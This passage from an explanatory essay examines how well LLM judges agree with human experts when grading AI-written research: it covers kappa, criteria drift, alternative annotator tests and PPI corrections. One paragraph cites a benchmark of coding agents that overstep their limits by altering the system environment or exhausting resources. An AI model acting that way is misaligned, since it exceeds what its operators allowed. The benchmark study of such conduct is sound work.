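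Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of API credit and additional credit for graphics processors. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for NeurIPS, on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The personality paper scored 2 and the TabPFN paper 1. The reviewers rated their own confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5.

The TabPFN review shows what such a grader can contribute. The agent had tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked well and concluded that no such signal would. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Nguyen knew from experience that those signals do fail, and recognised that the alarm the agent proposed instead was either an existing method or part of another one. A careful reader without that background could have caught the faulty inference, but probably not the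 lack of originality.

AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults. During the work, each agent could consult outside reviewing tools and a reviewing agent that saw only the finished paper and a review form. In the last internal review of the TabPFN paper, the reviewer objected that six hand-designed statistics could not establish a general negative. The human and AI reviewers of the personality paper both criticised the hand-picked traits and a personality measure based on counting typical words.

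The human experts treated the choice of data and examples as among the most damaging problems, while the AI reviews listed it alongside many minor concerns. The agents gave all these concerns similar weight and responded by adding caveats and narrowing claims when better experiments were needed. The AI reviewers were also more lenient than the experts. The internal reviews mostly returned a "weak reject", and one outside tool recommended accepting early drafts.

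The internal reviews never recommended acceptance, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that their study can't show whether AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, because both papers were bad. A reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Two bad papers provide no evidence about specificity and little about sensitivity to faults, since a reviewer that caught only 22% of bad papers would catch both about one time in 20 (0.22² ≈ 0.05). A fair test would include good papers on similar questions, such as the human authors' own, provided that the AI reviewers can't look them up.

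### Would the original authors be fair?

The graders knew an agent had written the papers, had their own answers to the questions, and were co-authors of the study. Any of these could have biased them. David Africa's review of the personality paper includes a comment, not meant for the formal review, that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". The agent had received only the research question, so taking a different direction from Africa's paper was not in itself a fault.

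Kirgis and colleagues accept that the lack of blinding is not ideal, but argue that the papers were unambiguously poor. They released the reviews and other materials so that other experts can judge. But at publication they withheld the agent's TabPFN paper and its detailed logs because the original paper was not yet public, so outsiders could check only the personality paper in full.

For these two papers, the reply is convincing. A borderline acceptance is a 4 on the six-point scale, so bias would have had to lower one paper's score by two points and the other's by three. Any reviewer could also confirm several of the faults. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, and the personality paper had no charts of its results in the main text. The reply would be much weaker for a better paper, where a bias of one point could decide the outcome. The evaluator could then add a second expert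 who doesn't know where the paper came from. A second review would also show how much experts differ, which can't be measured in this study because each paper had only one written expert review.

### Criteria that change during grading

Even a single expert may not apply the same standard from start to finish. Shankar and colleagues (2024) call this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?*, a study in which nine industry practitioners graded a language model's outputs. In the standard task, the model had to pick out well-known people, companies and other entities from tweets. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two of them began by failing any answer with an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing more answers, they wanted to require only that most of the entities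 be proper nouns.

The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but had to grade some outputs to find out what their criteria were. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed acceptable, just to be consistent with earlier grades. Such labels look reliable but no longer reflect the grader's opinion.

The study was small, and its participants were not scientists and did not grade research. But *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports similar shifts among domain experts, and research reports are more open to interpretation than lists of names.

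An invented example shows how changing the grading rule partway through can damage reference labels. Experts grade 60 submissions on whether the report discloses every change to the protocol. At first they fail any omission. Halfway through, after seeing many harmless omissions, they decide to fail only those that could affect the result. If six of the first 30 submissions failed for harmless omissions alone, a judge that applied the final rule perfectly would agree with the experts on only 54 of 60, or 90%, and all six disagreements would look like leniency by the judge. If the first 30 submissions came from one agent and the rest from another, the first agent's pass rate would also be 20 percentage points lower than under the final rule, only because its submissions were graded first.

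Evaluators can limit this by having experts settle the rubric on a trial batch and then grade new submissions in random order. If the rubric changes again, the experts have to regrade the earlier cases. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also advises keeping the experts' grades out of the judge's development and storing the rubric version with each grade, so that evaluators know which grades a change affects.

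Specific criteria may shift less. Lee and colleagues' scientists set their conditions before they saw any AI-written paper, and their later verdicts on whether the papers met the goal all matched the rubric-based grades. But after reading the papers, the scientists also made criticisms that no rubric item covered, eight about major weaknesses and 18 about scientific quality. Lee and colleagues suggest using such criticisms to improve later rubrics. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* points out that a new criterion may reflect a real standard or just the peculiarities of the outputs the expert happened to read. Testing the criterion on other submissions is a simple way to find out.

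## Measuring agreement between judge and expert

The simplest way to compare an LLM judge with an expert is percentage agreement, the share of items to which both give the same grade. But it can make a useless judge look good when nearly all the work deserves the same grade.

### Percentage agreement and kappa

In an invented example, an expert and a judge each decide whether some weak replications satisfy 200 rubric criteria.

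| | Expert passes | Expert fails |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 10 | 12 |
| Judge fails | 8 | 170 |

The judge and the expert agree on 180 of the 200 criteria, or 90%. But a judge that marked every criterion as failed without reading the work would agree with the expert on 182, or 91%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

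Chance agreement is the rate at which two graders would agree if each kept its own pass rate but assigned its passes at random. The expert passes 9% of the criteria and the judge 11%, so

chance agreement = 0.09 × 0.11 + 0.91 × 0.89 = 0.8198

kappa = (0.90 − 0.8198) / (1 − 0.8198) ≈ 0.45

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The judge that fails everything gets 0, because its observed agreement and chance agreement are both 91%.

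Kappa still combines two kinds of error, failing satisfied criteria and passing unsatisfied ones. The judge in the table recognised only 10 of the 18 satisfied criteria, a sensitivity of 56%, and 12 of its 22 passes were wrong. Its specificity was 93%. If an evaluator publishes the four counts, readers can calculate all of these figures.

Kappa and percentage agreement can move in opposite directions. In *ContextAdapt* (2026), a benchmark of how well models adapt to context, two LLM judges agreed on 90.8% of the items in the main dataset, with a kappa of 0.45. On a second dataset they agreed on 83.7%, but their kappa was slightly higher, at 0.49. The kappa formula implies that chance alone would have produced about 83% agreement on the first dataset and 68% on the second.

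When one grade is very rare, kappa can fall to zero or below even though the graders almost always agree. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, reports a kappa of 0.85 between Gemini-3-Flash and human graders on violations involving file reading. For two violations that agents seldom committed, changing the system environment and exhausting its resources, kappa was −0.01 and −0.02. Similarly, if an expert and a judge each flag two cases out of 200, but not the same two, they agree on 98% of the cases and their kappa is −0.01. With so few violations, neither figure is good evidence of how well the judge detects them, so the evaluator needs more examples of the rare fault.

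Like the F1 scores in JudgeEval, kappa depends on the share of criteria that the work satisfies. If the judge in the table kept its error rates but only 1% of the criteria were satisfied, its kappa would fall from 0.45 to 0.12.

### Scales, panels and rankings

Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements alike, so on a scale from 0 to 5, a 3 against a 4 counts as much as a 0 against a 4. Quadratic weighted kappa suits rubrics with several score levels because it squares the gap between the two scores, so a four-point gap counts 16 times as much as a one-point gap. It equals one minus the ratio of the average squared gap to the average squared gap expected by chance.

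Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of graders and with missing grades, so evaluators can use it when a panel of experts divides up the submissions.

If the purpose is to rank agents, the evaluator can use a rank correlation such as Spearman's ρ, which compares how two graders order the same items. It is 1 when the orders are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Rank correlation is unaffected by the level of the scores. A judge that scored every agent two points higher than the expert did would have a perfect rank correlation with the expert but a poor weighted kappa.

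### How often two experts agree

A kappa of 0.45 between the judge and an expert may be poor or close to the best achievable, depending on how well two experts agree on the same items. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) therefore had five experts grade the same answers and compared the judge's kappa with the ten kappas between pairs of experts.

In *The Alien Space of Science*, five experts with graduate degrees compared each of ten pairs of reports. The judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other only 58% of the time. If every expert picked one report from each pair, these figures imply that a judge that always sided with the majority would have matched between 72% and 78% of the individual verdicts. The actual judge matched the majority on eight of the ten pairs. Random guessing would do that well about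 5% of the time, so the judge's agreement with the majority was probably not due to chance. But ten pairs are too few to show that the judge agrees with experts more often than they agree with each other.

In other cases, experts agree with each other more often than the judge agrees with them. In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked experts to compare literature reviews written by people and by AI systems. Two experts agreed 86% of the time on which review would be more useful to a researcher, while an LLM judge, Qwen3-235B, agreed with the experts 61% of the time. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, which gave the judge half credit whenever the experts called a tie, whatever its answer.

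The scoring can't explain why the rankings differed, though. Experts ranked the human drafts first among ten sources, and the judge ranked them eighth. A second judge model agreed with the first 75% of the time, so an evaluator who had compared only the two models might have trusted both. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to preferences the models share, such as one for surface polish.

The same study shows why an agreement rate means little by itself. On the quality of the reviews' suggestions for further research, the judge agreed with experts 62% of the time, almost the same as on usefulness. Two experts agreed with each other only 56% of the time on this question. The judge therefore seems adequate by this measure, but it ranked the human drafts eighth, while the experts as a group ranked them first. The experts disagreed about many single comparisons but still shared an overall preference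 that the judge's ranking did not reflect.

Evaluators can also unknowingly make an unfair comparison between judge-expert agreement and agreement among experts. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), which studies teams of language models, a judge and four experts looked for invented values in long transcripts. The judge's kappa with the experts' majority vote was 0.71, while kappa among the experts was 0.40. The majority vote is more reliable than any one expert because individual mistakes cancel out, so the higher kappa doesn't show that the judge was better than an expert.

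Suppose each expert is right 80% of the time on a pass-or-fail question, the judge is right 75% of the time, and everyone's mistakes are independent. Two experts will agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. The judge will agree with the majority of three experts on 70%, so it looks better than an expert even though it is less accurate. The fair comparison is with a fourth expert, who would agree with that majority on 74%.

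### Single submissions and averages

A judge can be wrong about many individual submissions and still be nearly right about their average. In the table of 200 criteria, more than half of the judge's passes were wrong, but its pass rate of 11% was close to the expert's 9% because its false passes and false failures mostly cancelled out. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish between using a judge to filter outputs, where each decision matters, and using it to estimate how common a property is, which only requires an accurate total.

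Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured agreement at both levels. Ten agents chose simulated chemistry experiments to find out which of 20 possible reaction mechanisms had produced the data. Two LLM judges scored the agents' reasoning traces from 0 to 2. Two researchers with chemistry expertise scored 60 of the same traces, six per agent, without seeing the judges' scores or knowing which model had written each one. The table gives Spearman correlations, with the two judges' scores averaged.

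| What the graders scored | Level | Expert with expert | Judges with expert 1 | Judges with expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting how each mechanism would respond | Single traces | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| | Average per agent | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Designing an experiment to tell mechanisms apart | Single traces | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| | Average per agent | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.82 |

The judges agreed with each expert more closely on averages than on single traces, because averaging reduces random error. If a judge's score for one trace is typically off by 0.6 points in either direction, the average of six independent scores is off by about 0.6/√6, or 0.25 points. The benchmark's rankings use 120 traces per agent, so they should contain even less random error. Averaging does not reduce a consistent bias, such as the preference against human drafts in Zhao and colleagues' study.

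For predictions, the judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, at both levels. Kuroki and colleagues conclude that the judges' prediction scores meet their standard, which included a correlation of at least 0.70 on the averages. An evaluator could use these scores to say that one agent predicts better than another.

Experiment design is a harder case. On single traces, the judges' correlations with the experts were 0.41 and 0.54, well below the 0.73 between the experts, so a score from these judges would be a poor reason to reject an individual design. The correlations look better for averages, but those cover only ten agents. The 95% confidence interval for the judge-expert correlation of 0.58 runs from −0.12 to 0.88, and the interval for the correlation of 0.60 between the experts is just as wide. Kuroki and colleagues call the evidence for these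 scores positive but less consistent.

The judges' scores for individual designs were more reliable when both judges gave the top score. This happened in 21 traces, and each expert also gave the top score in 20 of them, although some of that agreement would occur anyway if the experts scored generously. No design in the sample got a 0 from both judges, so the study doesn't show whether an evaluator should trust a unanimous rejection.

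Ranking agents or comparing two versions of one agent requires the judge and expert to agree well on average scores, while accepting, rejecting or correcting a particular experiment requires them to agree well on single cases. Rank correlation ignores the level of the scores, so a ranking doesn't establish that any agent meets a fixed standard.

### Tuning the judge on its own test

An evaluator who finds poor agreement will usually rewrite the prompt or the rubric and try again. This is sensible, but the evaluator can no longer use the cases that guided the changes to measure how good the judge is.

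Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?*, tuned a judge to agree with a human expert. In their benchmark, SCOPE, models read the method of a machine-learning paper and plan its experiments. The judge, GPT-5.2, scores each plan from 0 to 5 on six aspects, such as the ablations and the choice of datasets. The expert scored plans for 60 tasks, and the team revised the judge's rubric and prompt until the weighted kappa reached a level they considered substantial, with final values between 0.73 and 0.80. They report no test of the finished judge on other tasks.

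The agent in the leaf experiment made the same mistake with its test photographs. Suppose an evaluator tries ten prompts on 60 cases, and with each prompt the judge would agree with the expert 80% of the time in the long run. Chance typically moves the measured agreement by about five points, so if the results were independent, the best of the ten would score about 88% on average. In practice, the judge makes many of the same mistakes with different prompts, which reduces this inflation. But rewriting the rubric to fix particular disagreements can increase the inflation, because it fits the rubric directly to those cases.

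Liu, Wu and colleagues conclude that their judge is about as reliable as a second human rater. But they had only one expert, so they couldn't measure how well two experts would agree. The true kappa for this judge may be close to the reported values, especially if the revisions mainly clarified vague wording. They could have checked this by measuring agreement on sixty new tasks.

The remedy is to set aside some of the expert-graded cases before tuning the judge, freeze the prompt and rubric after tuning, and then test once on those cases. If the evaluator tunes the judge again after a disappointing result, the next test needs new cases. Zhao and colleagues improved their judge by showing it examples of expert decisions about similar reviews, which raised the rank correlation on usefulness from 0.47 to 0.79. The improvement carried over to areas of AI research that they had held out.

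Fresh cases still leave uncertainty if there are few of them. For an agreement rate p measured on n independent cases, the 95% margin of error is roughly

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If the judge and expert agree on 90% of 60 cases, the 95% margin of error is about eight points either way. The Wilson interval, which is more accurate near 0% or 100%, runs from 80% to 95%. Halving the margin would take 240 cases. The 60 cases should come from separate submissions, because criteria from the same submission are not independent.

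The margin is much wider for rare grades. If experts pass 9% of criteria, a sample of 60 will include only five or six passes, too few to measure the judge's sensitivity. The evaluator can add more of the rare cases to the sample, but must then calculate sensitivity and specificity separately, because overall agreement and kappa would no longer describe the normal mix of work.

### AI and human reviewers at Agents4Science

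*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025 that required an AI agent as the main author of every paper. Three language models reviewed all 253 complete submissions on a scale from 1 to 6. The organisers had refined the models' shared prompt on separate papers from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, to maximise the correlation between AI and human scores. Human experts then reviewed the 79 Agents4Science papers with an average AI score of at least 4.0, without seeing the AI reviews.

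| AI reviewer | Average score, all 253 papers | Average gap from the human score, 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

Gemini's gap of 2.73 points is more than half the length of the scale, probably mostly because it scored too generously. Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had left experiments unfinished or shown only the positive results. Tuning for correlation would not have prevented this, because a reviewer who scores every paper far too high can still correlate well with the expert by ranking the papers in a similar order.

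The small gaps for GPT-5 and Claude are weaker evidence of agreement with the human reviewers than they look. The 79 papers were a selected group, and if their human scores were close together, a reviewer that gave every paper the same middling score could also have had a small gap. A correlation between each AI reviewer's scores and the human scores would help rule that out, but the report gives correlations only among the AI reviewers, which averaged 0.48.

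The selection also means that no human checked the 174 papers that the AI reviewers scored lowest, so the results can't show how many good papers the AI reviewers turned away. There is also no baseline for judging the human gap, because each paper had only one human expert. The NeurIPS experiments suggest that a second expert might have given quite a different score.

### May the judge replace an expert?

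None of these statistics sets a threshold for how much agreement is enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a yes-or-no test of whether the model represents a group of human graders as well as one of its members does. The test needs at least three people who have graded the same items, usually 50 to 100.

The test leaves out one expert, say A, and compares both A and the judge with the remaining experts on every item. It then calculates the share of items on which the judge matches the others at least as well as A does, and the share on which A matches them at least as well as the judge does. Ties count towards both shares. The judge beats A if

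judge's share > A's share − ε

and a paired t-test finds the result statistically significant. The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of the judge. The evaluator repeats this for every expert, corrects for having run several tests, and lets the judge replace a human if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose a judge and three experts each pass or fail 100 submissions, and we compare the judge with one of the experts, A, by how often each agrees with the other two. The judge and A tie on 82 submissions, mostly because they give the same grade. On the other 18, A agrees better with the other experts 14 times and the judge four times. Ties count for both, so the judge scores 86% and A scores 96%. Without an allowance for the difference, the judge falls short. Calderon and colleagues recommend an allowance, ε, of 0.2 when the humans are experts. The judge's score then only has to be significantly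 above 76%, and it meets that requirement. A judge can therefore pass the test even if the expert does better on 14 of the 18 submissions where they don't tie.

Rare grades make this worse. If three experts agreed perfectly on 200 criteria and passed 18 of them, a judge that failed everything would have a share of 91% against each expert's 100%. With ε at 0.2, the judge's share needs to be clearly above 80%, so the judge would beat all three experts. Calderon and colleagues suggest a modified version of the test for unbalanced grades, and an evaluator looking for uncommon faults should use it or choose a much smaller ε.

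*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer test that corrects for chance. The test repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human grades for each, swaps one grade for the judge's, and measures Krippendorff's alpha before and after the swap. The judge passes if, with 95% confidence, it doesn't increase the panel's disagreement by more than 10%. This allowance shrinks as the experts' agreement improves. In the example above, the experts never disagree, so the allowance is zero and the judge that failed everything would not pass.

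This version also suits expert review better because the same experts don't have to grade every item, but each item needs at least three human grades. Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items are often enough. They recommend the test only when the alpha among the human graders is at least 0.2, because below that there is little shared opinion for a judge to match.

They tested 18 language models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). With the best of five prompts for each combination, they passed in 95 (47%). The 47% may be slightly too high, since picking the best of several results has the same weakness as tuning on the test sample. Whether a model passed depended mainly on the task, so a pass on one kind of grading is little reason to skip the test on another.

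A judge can also pass because the experts are inconsistent. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), two LLM judges and three experts checked whether answers stated particular claims. Both judges beat all three experts in Calderon and colleagues' test with ε at 0.2. The judges' average kappas with an expert were 0.59 and 0.55, compared with 0.48 between two experts. But the evaluators had decided in advance to call a judge adequate only if alpha among the experts reached 0.80 for one question and 0.667 for the other. It reached only 0.53 and 0.49, so they said the judges aligned with a noisy panel and did not claim that they were better than the experts.

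Both tests compare the judge with one member of a panel. Replacing the whole panel with the judge is riskier, because no other experts are left to outvote a bad grade.

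## Correcting the judge's scores with a small expert sample

An LLM judge's average score can be badly wrong even if it has graded thousands of submissions. Suppose experts would pass 30% of a large batch of experiments. The judge passes 85% of the submissions that experts would pass (its sensitivity for passing work) and fails 80% of those they would fail (its specificity). It therefore reports a pass rate of

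0.30 × 0.85 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 39.5%

The judge wrongly passes 14% of the batch and wrongly fails 4.5%, so its pass rate is 9.5 points too high. This error is a bias in how the judge grades, so a larger batch would not remove it.

### Why more judge grades don't remove the bias

If θ is the true pass rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, the judge's expected pass rate is

p = θ × Se + (1 − θ) × (1 − Sp)

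Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, point out that the two kinds of error cancel at only one pass rate, (1 − Sp)/(2 − Se − Sp), which is 57% for this judge. The judge scores batches below that rate too high and batches above it too low. An agent with a true pass rate of 90% would get 78.5%, and a real gap of 60 points between two agents would shrink to 39.

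The judge agrees with the experts on 81.5% of the submissions, with a kappa of 0.60, but neither figure measures the judge's bias. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that, at this pass rate, 81.5% agreement is compatible with any bias up to 18.5 points in either direction. It also describes an extreme case where a model grades better models on two-choice questions by comparing their answers with its own. If the better models correctly answer every question the judge does, the judge ranks them in reverse order, because it marks each additional correct answer wrong for differing from its own.

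Grading more submissions reduces only the error due to chance. With 1,000 judged submissions, the 95% confidence interval for the judge's pass rate is 36.5% to 42.5%. With 100,000, it narrows to 39.2% to 39.8%, but the judge's pass rate still differs from the true one.

Having a judge grade the same work repeatedly doesn't solve the problem either, since it tends to repeat its mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate the same answers ten times. The ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.1 and 1.8 independent ones, and twenty ratings would raise the upper figure only from 1.81 to 1.89. Different models also share mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, and their errors overlapped so much that the panel was equivalent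 to about two independent judges.

### Inverting the error rates

An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can solve the equation above for the true pass rate:

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1) = (0.395 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.80 − 1) = 30%

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, a 1978 correction for imperfect diagnostic tests. Its denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad work equally often. Here J is 0.65. Dividing by J restores the gaps between agents that the judge's errors narrowed, but also magnifies chance errors.

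The typical size of those chance errors is the standard error, which is the square root of the variance and measures how far an estimate tends to fall from its long-run average. For the judge's raw pass rate on 1,000 submissions, it is √(0.395 × 0.605/1,000), or 1.5 points. Dividing by J raises it to 2.4 points. That would be excellent, but it holds only if the evaluator knows the judge's error rates exactly.

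In practice, the evaluator has to estimate them from the expert sample, the submissions that both the experts and the judge have graded. Suppose it contains 100 submissions in addition to the 1,000 that only the judge has graded. About 30 of them will be passing and 70 failing. With n judged submissions, m₁ passing and m₀ failing ones in the expert sample, Lee, Zeng and colleagues give the variance as

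[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

In the example, the three terms in the brackets are 0.00024, 0.00112 and 0.00038. Their sum divided by 0.65² is 0.0041, which gives a standard error of 6.4 points. The experts' pass rate on the same 100 submissions has a smaller standard error, √(0.30 × 0.70/100) or 4.6 points, so the evaluator would do better to ignore the judge and use that rate.

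The method suits tasks where the judge is accurate and there are far more cases than people could grade. Kim and colleagues, who compared human and AI reviews of journal papers, used a language model to decide whether the two criticisms in each of 65,704 pairs made the same point. On hand-labelled pairs, the model's sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%, so it would label about 3.2% of unrelated pairs as matches. An apparent match rate of 5% would therefore correspond to a true rate of about 2.1%. When the apparent rate fell below 3.2%, they set the corrected rate to zero.

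### Subtracting the average error

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, skips the two error rates and measures their combined effect. In the expert sample, the evaluator subtracts the expert's grade from the judge's, counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, and averages the differences. The corrected pass rate is

judge's average on the 1,000 − average of (judge − expert) on the 100

On average this gives 39.5 − 9.5, or 30%. The estimate is unbiased whatever errors the judge makes, as long as the experts grade a random sample of the same batch. The next section covers other ways of choosing the sample.

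Its variance is

p(1 − p)/n + variance of (judge − expert)/m

where m is the size of the expert sample. The difference is +1 for 14% of submissions, −1 for 4.5% and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.185 − 0.095², or 0.176. With n = 1,000 and m = 100, the total is 0.0020 and the standard error is 4.5 points. A thousand judge grades have improved the experts' 4.6 by about a tenth of a point.

Plain PPI can make the estimate less precise. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), it improves precision only when the variance of the judge's grades is less than twice their covariance with the experts' grades, a measure of how closely the two move together. In the example, the variance is 0.239 and twice the covariance is 0.273, so PPI helps only slightly. If the judge's specificity were 75% instead of 80%, the standard error would be 4.8 points, worse than using the experts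 alone.

*PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the judge a weight, λ. For an average, the estimate is

experts' average + λ × (judge's average on the 1,000 − judge's average on the 100)

A weight of 0 uses only the experts, and a weight of 1 is plain PPI. The best weight is

λ = covariance / [(1 + m/n) × variance of the judge's grades] = 0.1365 / (1.1 × 0.239) = 0.52

This weight lowers the standard error to 3.7 points. Two invented expert samples, both from the batch with a true pass rate of 30%, show why a partial correction works better than a full one.

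| | Sample A | Sample B |
|---|---|---|
| Experts pass | 35 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Judge passes, among those the experts pass | 30 of 35 | 26 of 30 |
| Judge passes, among those the experts fail | 13 of 65 | 10 of 70 |
| Estimate from experts alone | 35.0% | 30.0% |
| Plain PPI | 31.5% | 33.5% |
| PPI++ with a weight of 0.52 | 33.2% | 31.8% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 29.7% | 34.8% |

Sample A contains unusually good submissions by chance. The judge passes 43% of them, compared with 39.5% of the batch, and the correction rightly lowers the estimate. Sample B is typical of the batch, but the judge happens to make fewer false passes on it. The judge passes only 36%, which makes the sample look worse than the batch, so the correction wrongly raises the estimate. An evaluator can't tell which case applies, and the weight of 0.52 is the best compromise over many samples.

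The next table compares the methods. Its last column gives the number of expert grades that would be equally precise without a judge.

| Method | Standard error | Equivalent expert grades |
|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 4.6 points | 100 |
| Rogan-Gladen, error rates estimated from the 100 | 6.4 points | 51 |
| Plain PPI | 4.5 points | 105 |
| PPI++ | 3.7 points | 151 |
| Rogan-Gladen, error rates known exactly | 2.4 points | 371 |

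### When inverting the error rates is better

With a fresh random sample, PPI++ is the best choice for pass-or-fail grades. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that no other method of the usual kind has a smaller variance in large samples, and that plain PPI beats Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect.

Rogan-Gladen is more useful when the evaluator already has many expert grades from earlier work. In the example, about 430 old grades with the same mix of passes and fails would make it as precise as PPI++ with 100 new ones, with no new expert grading. The old submissions can also have a different pass rate. If half of them had passed, the judge's average error on them would be only 2.5 points, so plain PPI would correct the new batch from 39.5% to 37%. Rogan-Gladen would still give 30%, because it uses separate error rates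 for passing and failing work.

This works only if those error rates are the same for the old and new submissions. They can differ between agents, and a later section covers that case.

Rogan-Gladen also needs a fairly good judge. If sensitivity and specificity were both 65%, J would be 0.30. With 100 expert grades, Rogan-Gladen's standard error would then be 16.7 points, against 4.4 for PPI++, which would give such a judge little weight. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found an even lower J when Mistral Large graded Gemma 3 12B's answers to a set of biology questions. J was 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.25, so the judge may have been no better than chance. Dividing by 0.09 would also magnify any random error elevenfold. Fiedler recommends reporting J with every corrected score.

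### Why the gain is so small

The value of the judge's grades depends on ρ, their correlation with the experts' grades. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives the equivalent number of expert grades as

m / [1 − ρ² × (1 − m/N)]

where N is the total number of submissions, here 1,100. In the example ρ is 0.61 and ρ² is 0.37, so the formula gives 151. With unlimited judge grades it would give 159. After the first thousand, then, even a million more judge grades would be worth only eight more expert grades.

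The judge's grades account for 37% of the variance in the experts' grades, and only experts can supply information about the other 63%. The judge's grades match the experts' on 81.5% of submissions, but failing every submission would match on 70%, so the agreement rate makes the judge seem more informative than it is.

More accurate judges help much more. With the same pass rate and sample sizes, a judge with 90% sensitivity and specificity would make 100 expert grades as useful as about 220 without a judge, and one with 95% would make them as useful as about 346. The best judge in the study by Peng and colleagues averaged 94.7% across sensitivity and specificity on research reports, but it judged one carefully edited criterion at a time, which is easier than deciding whether a whole experiment is sound.

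### The halving limit

Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge no more accurate than the model it grades can at best halve the number of expert grades needed. More exactly, if

0.5 ≤ judge's agreement with the experts ≤ model's true pass rate

then ρ² is at most 0.5, and the equivalent number of expert grades is at most doubled. The limit applies to every unbiased method that uses random samples and pass-or-fail grades, however many grades the judge provides.

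The same judge becomes less useful as agents improve. For an agent that passes 90% of the time, the judge in the example would agree with the experts on 84.5% of submissions, whereas passing every submission unread would give 90% agreement. Here ρ² is only 0.23, so even with unlimited judge grades, 100 expert grades would be only as informative as 129 without the judge.

For the batch with a 30% pass rate, the condition fails, since the judge's agreement of 81.5% is far above 30%. Dorner and colleagues also give a limit for this case. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the agent, with ε no greater than 1, the limit is a factor of 2/ε. The judge is wrong on 18.5% of submissions and the agent fails 70%, so ε is 0.26 and the limit is about 7.6. The actual factor can't exceed 1.59, well below this limit, because the judge's correlation with the experts is too low for a larger saving.

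The factor of two is also the threshold above which Rogan-Gladen is worthwhile. With unlimited judge grades and error rates estimated from a fresh random sample, the variance formulas imply that it is more precise than the experts' grades alone only if ρ² is above 0.5. An evaluator with only a fresh sample should therefore not use Rogan-Gladen when the halving limit applies.

In experiments with models from 2024, the factor stayed below two in nearly every case and was often much lower. With pass-or-fail grades, it exceeded two only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. Letting the judge state a probability instead of a yes or no helped a little, raising the factor slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, which was only 5% less accurate than its judge.

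These questions are about as hard to judge as to answer. Dorner and colleagues say that larger savings are possible when grading is much easier than the task, as it may be for some scientific experiments. For example, checking whether training photographs leaked into the test set is easier than designing a good classifier, especially for a judge that has the code. But recognising a subtle flaw in a method may be as hard as avoiding it.

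### Simulations and applications in 2026

Chen and colleagues simulated batches of 2,000 items with pass rates from 10% to 90%, judges with error rates of 20% to 40%, and human grades for 1%, 5% or 10% of the items. PPI++ typically gave confidence intervals 35% to 55% narrower than plain PPI. When the judge was right only 60% of the time, Rogan-Gladen's intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

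They then used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. Their judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models. The corrections used people's votes on a random 10% of the comparisons, or 41 to 49 votes per pair of models.

| Method | Average width of the 90% confidence interval |
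|---|---|
| PPI++ | 27 to 30 points |
| Plain PPI | 35 to 44 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 76 to 96 points |

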